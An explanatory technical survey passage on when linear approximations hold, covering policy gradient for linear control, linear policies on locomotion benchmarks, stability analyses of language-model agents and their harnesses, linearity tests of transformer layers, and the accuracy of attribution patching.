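An agent can also find the gain without a model by adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that this policy gradient method reaches the best gain. The result is not obvious, because with three or more state dimensions two gain matrices may each stabilize a system while their average does not. They showed that the cost C(K) nevertheless satisfies

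C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ·‖∇C(K)‖²

where K* is the best gain and λ a constant that depends on the problem. If the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero as well, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad solution.

For the proof to apply, the first gain must already stabilize the system. In the one-dimensional example, the cost from a starting deviation of 1 is (0.56 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²), which is finite only for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range the cost is infinite and has no slope to follow. The starting states must also vary in every direction, or the system must receive random disturbances, because otherwise some entries of the gain may never affect the cost. The proof covers linear dynamics with a visible state and does not extend to neural policies.

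Policy gradient also needs a lot of data. When Recht tried to control the position and velocity of a simulated mass, one run of ten steps was enough to estimate the dynamics and calculate a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples.

Treating an estimated model as true can fail even when the system is linear. Recht's example is a simplified data centre with three heat sources, each of which warms by 1% per step without cooling. In a version with one source, where effort is penalized 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, the correct gain is about 0.042. If the agent wrongly estimates the growth factor as 0.9 instead of 1.01, its model predicts that the heat will fade without cooling, and it chooses a gain of about 0.005. The temperature then keeps rising by 0.5% per step. In Recht's simulations, controllers that treated the estimate as exact frequently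 failed to stabilize the system. Controllers designed to work for every model within the estimated margin of error were much safer.

### Linear policies that run

Running robots have complicated dynamics that change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) nevertheless trained linear policies to move six simulated bodies. They also tried policies that passed the observations through fixed random sine functions and then through a trained linear map. These policies are linear in their trained weights but not in the state.

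A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies with an even simpler method. They nudged the gain matrix in random directions, compared the rewards from opposite nudges, and moved the matrix towards the better ones. The last column shows their best result over many settings, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

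| Task | Linear policy, 2017 | Random sine features, 2017 | Neural network | Best linear policy, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

Neural methods scored higher than linear policies on some tasks. On the half-cheetah, the neural method SAC reached about 11,500 after ten million simulated steps, compared with 5,024 for a linear policy trained by random search. On the walker, the neural method PPO scored about 3,500 after a million steps, and random search scored 894. The gap on the walker probably reflects slow training, since a linear policy eventually scored 11,389. Results also varied with the random seed. Over 100 seeds, random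 search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker. Some of the humanoids it trained hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

### What the running scores measured

These results prove that linear policies exist for the tasks, which many researchers had not expected. They are weaker evidence that linear feedback captures what running requires.

The scoring is part of the problem. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, and Mania and colleagues point out that it can therefore earn nearly 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. The 2017 linear policy and the neural network each scored only about 1,500 more. Rajeswaran and colleagues had set their threshold for proficiency at 5,280.

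The starting positions were also very similar. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a walker walked well when it started upright and near its usual gait, but fell after a small push and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn when they changed its heading. They then made the tasks harder, for example by starting some walkers on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. A policy with 500 random sine features did best, followed by a neural network. More varied starting positions also helped policies withstand pushes that had not occurred in training. The original tasks only required a policy to work in a narrow range of states, where a linear rule is much more likely to be good enough.

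Recht concluded that the benchmarks were much easier than people had thought, and suspected that policies were exploiting approximations in the simulator instead of learning reasonable ways to walk.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the state from the policy. Each joint followed a rhythm set in advance,

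desired position = a·sin(θ + φ) + b

with one frequency for the forward swing and another for the rest of the cycle. (A simple controller still converted these positions into motor torques.) Across five of the tasks, this baseline did better than linear policies trained by random search and about as well as PPO, though it did not reach SAC's best scores. If a policy that ignores the state can compete, a high score is poor evidence that another policy uses the state well.

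The baseline also did better on a real cat-sized, four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the baseline's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Random pushes hurt the baseline because it could not respond to them, so pushing a robot tests feedback better than timing its run on flat ground.

### A limit on force

Real actuators have a maximum force. In the system x_next = 1.2x + u, the rule u = −0.7x brings the state back to zero from every starting point. Now suppose that u cannot exceed 1 in size. Up to |x| = 1.43, the rule never asks for more than that, and the linear model remains exact. Further out, a positive state follows

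x_next = 1.2x − 1

which leaves x = 5 unchanged and multiplies any distance from 5 by 1.2. A start at 4.9 falls to about 1.2 after 20 steps, while a start at 5.1 climbs to about 8.8 and keeps growing. No other controller could rescue the second start, because even the largest allowed push is too weak to offset the growth.

Data from states below 1.43 fit the linear model perfectly, so the limit cannot be detected from them. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so one will eventually carry the state past 5, although the linear theory predicts that the state stays near zero forever.

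### Optimal but fragile

A controller can also fail when its model is almost exactly right. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle proved that optimal linear control with an estimator can have arbitrarily small stability margins. His example has two state variables:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

The agent measures x₁ with some error, w is a random disturbance, and the cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². If q = 60 and the agent observes both variables perfectly, the optimal rule is u = −10(x₁ + x₂). This rule keeps the system stable whenever the actuator has more than a fifth of its assumed strength, with no upper limit.

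If the agent has to estimate the state instead, and w is 60 times as intense as the measurement error, the estimator's gains are also 10. The optimal controller then becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than in the model. Raising both 60s to 9,600 reduces that margin to 0.01%. The estimator subtracts each action's predicted effect, so a small error in the actuator's strength corrupts the estimate as well as the state. Separating estimation from control gives the best performance if the model is exact, but it doesn't guarantee any tolerance for error.

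### Linear value estimates that diverge

Many learning agents estimate the value of each state, meaning the total future reward from there. Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that this learning can diverge even when the estimates are linear in the weights. Rajeswaran and colleagues' description of convergence as guaranteed for a large class of these methods, including Q-learning, with linear estimates is therefore too broad.

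A smaller example shows how this happens. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The agent has a single weight w and estimates the values of the two states as w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values. It discounts future rewards by 10% per step, so it moves its estimate for each state towards 0.9 times its estimate for the next one. With step size h, an update at state 1 multiplies w by 1 + 0.8h, because 0.9 × 2w is further from zero than w, and an update at state 2 multiplies w by 1 − 0.4h.

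If h is 0.1 and the agent updates both states equally often, w grows about 37-fold in 100 rounds. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because each update also moves the target. In gradient descent, by contrast, steps below the 2/h threshold prevent the instability. If the agent learned only from its own experience, it would spend nearly all its time in state 2 and w would shrink to zero. The instability therefore comes from learning on a different mix of states than the agent's own behaviour produces, as agents do when they reuse old data.

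### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that selects what the model sees, carries out its tool calls, checks its work and determines when it stops. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the harness as the controller of a closed loop. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Replacing the simplest harness with the most elaborate one, which checked each step and could return to an earlier state, raised the share of solved tasks by 8.5 to 13 percentage points. Switching models within the same harness changed the share by only 2.5 to 5 points.

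They had chosen models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the second figure low, and gaps of a few points on 100 tasks could be due to chance. The harness effect is large enough to take seriously and shows that checking and recovery help real agents, but it doesn't test a control model. Zhang and colleagues define stability as an expected distance to the goal that never increases. They also define measures of how quickly relevant information leaves the context and how late corrections arrive, but they measured none of the three in the experiment. Their definition of stability may also be too strict for a coding agent, which sometimes has to break working code before improving it.

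Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse agents that change their own controllers. They distinguish five levels of agency: following a fixed rule, adapting parameters, choosing among strategies, rearranging the workflow, and changing goals or designing new controllers. Even two stable controllers can make an unstable agent if it switches between them too often. In a simplified form, their condition for stability is

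γ − L·ρ − β·τ − (ln ν)/T > 0

where γ is the rate at which the system settles if the agent stops changing itself. The other terms are the costs of adapting at speed ρ, of a total delay τ, and of switching every T seconds on average, when each switch can multiply the deviation measure by ν. In one simulation, the sum was 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the system settled. With faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching, it was −4.662, and the system diverged. An agent that always switches to whatever looks best at the moment can therefore destabilize itself.

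The theorem also applies to nonlinear systems, but it requires constants that Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be hard to obtain for language models. They tested it only on small simulated systems with two state variables and no language model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that violates it may still be stable. The theorem's definition of stability is a bigger limitation for agents that revise their goals. It requires the environment, the controller's parameters and the continuously changing goal variables to all return to a fixed point, so an agent that permanently adopted a new goal would not count as stable, even if its behaviour were steady.

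*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys a more cautious design, in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor that sets targets or limits while a fast conventional controller keeps the physical system stable. This design treats slow answers as delays, failed calls as lost messages, and hallucinations as bounded disturbances. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the whole system should stay bounded too. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and say the field's central open problem is that stability proofs are widely lacking. Guarantees are strongest when a language model writes a controller that engineers verify before use, and weakest when the model chooses the actions itself.

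Bounding the linear model's errors is the difficult part. Suppose a language model sets a target r for the system with limited force, and the inner controller applies a force of −0.2r − 0.7(x − r), capped at a magnitude of 1. The linear model predicts that the state x will settle at whatever target is set. But if the language model sets a target of 6, the state rises past 5 and then grows without limit. A filter that rejected targets near or above 5 would prevent this, but its designer would have to know that threshold.

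Researchers could look for such a limit in a coding or research agent by experiment, although nobody can calculate it from equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues propose recording how often an agent returns to useful work within a given number of steps after an error. Researchers could plant errors of increasing severity, such as one corrupted file and then ten, and measure how often the agent recovers at each level. In a stable linear model, an error shrinks at the same long-run rate whatever its initial size. An agent with a limited context window and a step limit may instead recover reliably up to some severity and rarely beyond it, like the system with limited force.

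## Which checks reveal that a linear approximation has failed?

Researchers can usually catch a bad linear approximation before it does harm by making a few real changes to the network, of the kind and size they plan to make later, and comparing the results with the approximation's predictions. Popular tests of linearity often miss the failure because they measure how well a linear map fits existing data or reproduces a single output. Even a good test can miss failures on changes or inputs that researchers didn't try.

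### How the residual stream inflates a score

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a matrix can turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. They centred both sets of activations, X and Y, scaled each to a total squared length of 1, and calculated

score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means that some matrix predicts the next layer perfectly. Layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models all scored close to 1, and the main reported score was 0.99.

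But each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so most of Y is a copy of X. Suppose a layer receives a vector of length 100 and adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The new vector has a squared length of 100² + 10² = 10,100, of which the update contributes only 100. Copying the input explains 99% of the squared length, so the layer would score 0.99 even if its update were random noise.

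Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed that each block's update to the residual stream was small. When they subtracted the stream and tested the updates alone, linearity fell significantly. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured how linear the updates were in Mistral 7B. A linear map explained 17% of the first block's update, 58% near the middle of the network and 93% in the last block. In the much smaller GPT-2, the figure was about 95% throughout. These figures may be too high, because Salfati seems to have fitted and scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens, and Mistral's maps had 4,096 input dimensions, which makes overfitting easier.

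Replacing a block with its linear map is a harder test. Replacing Mistral's last block this way raised perplexity by only 1.71, but when Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, perplexity rose by 151 and the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement changed the activations that reached other blocks, so maps that fitted the original activations no longer applied.

### Good fits that predict badly

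A high share of explained variance can also hide a serious failure. Salfati kept only the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2's middle layers and measured how well the model still predicted text:

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Later layers evidently depend on directions that contribute very little variance.

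A good fit also doesn't guarantee good predictions about interventions. Suppose y = x³, but the data contain only x = −1 and x = 1. The line y = x fits these points perfectly, but the curve's slope at both is 3, so moving x from 1 to 1.1 raises y by about 0.33, not the 0.1 the line predicts. If x had a Gaussian distribution, the slope of the best-fitting line would equal the curve's average local slope. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compares the best linear fit with the average local slope for transformer layers. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 on artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but only 0.44 on the real activations.

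A large fitting error can be a useful sign that a linear approximation has failed, but its exact size may not show how badly. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted local linear maps to the layers of small language models, then replaced each layer's output with its map's output. The model's predictions changed about 12 times as much for the tokens with the highest errors as for those with the lowest. However, the correlation between the error and the change in predictions was 0.80 among the lowest-error tokens and only 0.06 among the highest-error tokens, so the error didn't show which high-error tokens would have the largest changes.

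### Exact at one input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) reproduced the outputs of several language models by multiplying their inputs by matrices. With 32-bit arithmetic, the error was about a millionth of the output's variation.

In a transformer's nonlinear steps, normalization divides activations by their overall size, many activation functions multiply a number by a gate, and attention averages vectors using weights that depend on the input. Golden calculated these sizes, gates and weights for one input and then held them constant, which left only linear operations.

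One common activation function is x·g(x), where the gate g(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, so a linear approximation that fixes the gate at 0.88 reproduces the output exactly. But the gate rises with x, so the function's true slope at 2 is 1.09, and the approximation underestimates the effect of a small step by about 19%. At x = −2, the approximation gives −1.76, while the real output is −0.24.

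An exact match at one input is no evidence that a function is linear, because any nonzero number is some constant times any other nonzero number. Golden acknowledges that the linear map fails a short distance from its input and differs for every input. The map may still help describe a single computation. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, its main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Golden". But predicting the effect of a small change to the input requires the ordinary Jacobian, which does not reproduce the output.

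### The relative remainder

A better measure compares changes:

relative remainder = |true change − predicted change| / |true change|

The relative remainder is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. In the residual-stream example, copying the input predicts no update, so it is 1 even though the linearity score is 0.99.

In the two-weight network introduced at the start, raising both weights from 1 to 2.5 changes the slope by 5.25. The linear model predicts a change of 3, so the relative remainder is 2.25/5.25, or 43%. The earlier figure of 75% divides the same error by the predicted change instead. If the true change is close to zero, the ratio can become very large, and the absolute error is more informative.

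### The halving test

If a function is smooth and the step is small enough, halving the step should cut the remainder to a quarter. In the two-weight network, it falls from 2.25 to 0.5625, exactly a quarter. If the remainder shrinks by a factor close to 4, we can also calculate a safe step. For example, a remainder that is 75% of the predicted change at a step of 1.5 should be about 5% of it at a step of 0.1.

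Other ratios suggest particular faults. If halving the step only halves the error, the slope is wrong, as with Golden's frozen gate or a bug in the gradient code. If the ratio jumps around, the step probably crosses a region where the function behaves differently. For example, as x moves from −6 to 6, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0.002 to 0.998, but its slope at −6 predicts a rise of only 0.03. Successive halvings of the step divide the error by 2, 13, 8 and 5, and the ratio approaches 4 only once the step stays within the flat part of the curve. With very small steps, rounding errors can spoil the test.

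The test requires two runs of the network per direction, plus one for the starting point. It covers only the direction tried, so testing the two weights one at a time would again reveal no error.

### The additivity test

To find errors that appear only in combination, researchers can make two changes u and v separately and together, always starting from the same point w:

interaction = [f(w + u + v) − f(w)] − [f(w + u) − f(w)] − [f(w + v) − f(w)]

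In a linear model, the effect of two changes made together equals the sum of their separate effects. In the two-weight network, raising either weight alone by 1.5 changes the slope by 1.5, but raising both by 1.5 changes it by 5.25 rather than 3. The difference of 2.25 is the interaction between the weights, and it accounts for all of the linear approximation's error.

A reader of *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* proposed a simpler version, f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y). For f(x) = x + 1, whose graph is a straight line, this gives −1 instead of 0 because it adds the constant once and subtracts it twice. Measuring every change from the same starting point avoids the problem.

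A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, too many to test one by one. Researchers can instead change a random group of components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. Positive and negative interactions may cancel within a group, so testing several groups is more reliable. Even when the effects add up, a linear approximation can fail because each effect may itself be nonlinear. The function x² + y², for example, has no interaction between x and y, but a linear prediction of either variable's effect is still wrong.

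### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers can apply these checks directly, because one of their standard linear approximations has an exact counterpart, activation patching. Suppose a model is given a prompt about the city of Barcelona and has to name the country. To find out which components matter, researchers also run the model on the same prompt with Beijing as the city. They then rerun the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation a replaced by its value a′ from the Beijing run, and measure the change in the score for "Spain". This requires a separate run for every component, and a 70-billion-weight model can have 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

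Attribution patching estimates each effect as

(a′ − a)·∇L(a)

where L is the score. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching (AtP) on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. It beat the other fast methods they tried but missed some important components, for two main reasons.

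One is saturated attention. When only one key changes, an attention weight follows the S-shaped curve above. If the head almost ignores a word, the gradient is nearly zero, even if replacing the key would make the head attend only to that word. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculated the new attention weights exactly and linearized only the steps after them. This takes less computation than two forward passes.

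The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. To disrupt the cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer. Of the three worst misses this corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

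Layer normalization was another possible cause of attribution patching's errors, because its nonlinearity affects the whole residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. Attribution patching was about equally inaccurate in both.

### Estimating the error in advance

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in five model families and tried to predict them. When a replacement moves an activation by δ, the leading error term is ½·δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the score through the rest of the network. Calculating this term takes about three times as long as a backward pass.

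They added this term to the estimate. In another version, they split the replacement into K smaller steps and corrected each one. Each step's remaining error is proportional to 1/K³, and there are K steps, so the total error falls as 1/K². The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
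| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, giving a larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, naming a recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming a recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, naming a recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the fourth row, a single correction doubled the error because the step was too large for a quadratic approximation. The factual recall result is harder to explain. For a smooth function, estimates over enough small steps must add up to the true effect, yet five steps barely helped, and another method with ten steps did about as well. Either the effect changes very unevenly along the path, or the estimates and exact measurements differ in some other way.

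Dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the linear estimate gives a reliability score that estimates the relative error without running the true replacement. In the two-weight network, this score is exactly d/2, or 0.75 for a step of 1.5. On Pythia-410M, the score had an AUC of 0.70 for detecting errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these errors, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error above 50%. The AUC rose above 0.97 after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest steps or the smallest true effects.

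The reliability score also flagged an attention head in GPT-2 whose effect the linear estimate had understated by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

A check based only on the component's own activation function would not have worked, because that function's curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response. Corrections based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

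### Which components to check

Running exact replacements for the components with the largest estimates exposes overestimates but misses any component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore also replaced random groups of low-ranked components and used the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component they had missed. The calculation assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive.

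Errors in the largest estimates are also a poor guide to errors elsewhere. In one example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. The remaining errors on a prompt tended to have the same sign, so a small sample could be used to correct them all. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements per layer. They used some on a sample from across the whole range of estimates and the rest on the largest estimates, then added the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. This took one to two seconds per layer and reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the largest estimates. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error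 in eight of nine settings.

Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. In two models, they cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but in one of those models they raised it by 52% on the task of naming a recipient.

### Two robot controllers

A successful check on one model is weak evidence about another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing objects or reversing "left" and "right". They then estimated each layer's effect on the error in the predicted movement and ran the true replacements for some layers.

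The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the true effects was 0.946 for GR00T and 0.089 for π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, the true effects at four of π0.5's layers were strongly negative, but attribution patching predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive. Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251. The two models differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

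Measures of similarity between activations can give false reassurance. In GR00T, reversing a direction barely changed a standard similarity measure but had some of the largest effects on the model's predicted movements. Small changes in activations can have large effects if later layers are sensitive to them.

### Warning signs and costs

Attribution patching is unusually easy to check, because one more run of the model gives an exact answer. Checking the influence of training data can require retraining, and checking a model of an agent requires letting the agent act. The table lists the earliest practical warning sign for each use of linearity.

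| Use of linearity | Earliest warning sign | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a training run from its start | The kernel changes early in training | One gradient per test example at each checkpoint |
| Choosing a training step size | Sharpness approaches the stability threshold | Repeated second-derivative calculations, each about three times a backward pass |
| Adding weight changes | One task's change alters outputs on another task | One evaluation per pair of tasks |
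| Estimating the influence of training data | Predictions fail for a few random removals | At least one retraining run per removal |
| Reading a property with a probe | The probe fails on a new kind of data | Labelled examples of that kind |
| Steering with a fixed vector | The effect stops growing with the push, or some inputs move backwards | One set of outputs per strength |
| Using one linear model of the layers for all prompts | Jacobians differ between prompts | One Jacobian per layer and prompt |
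| Attribution patching | Exact replacements disagree with estimates on a random sample | One forward pass per component and prompt |
| Predicting an agent with a linear control model | The agent recovers from small errors but not larger ones | Many complete runs in a safe test environment |
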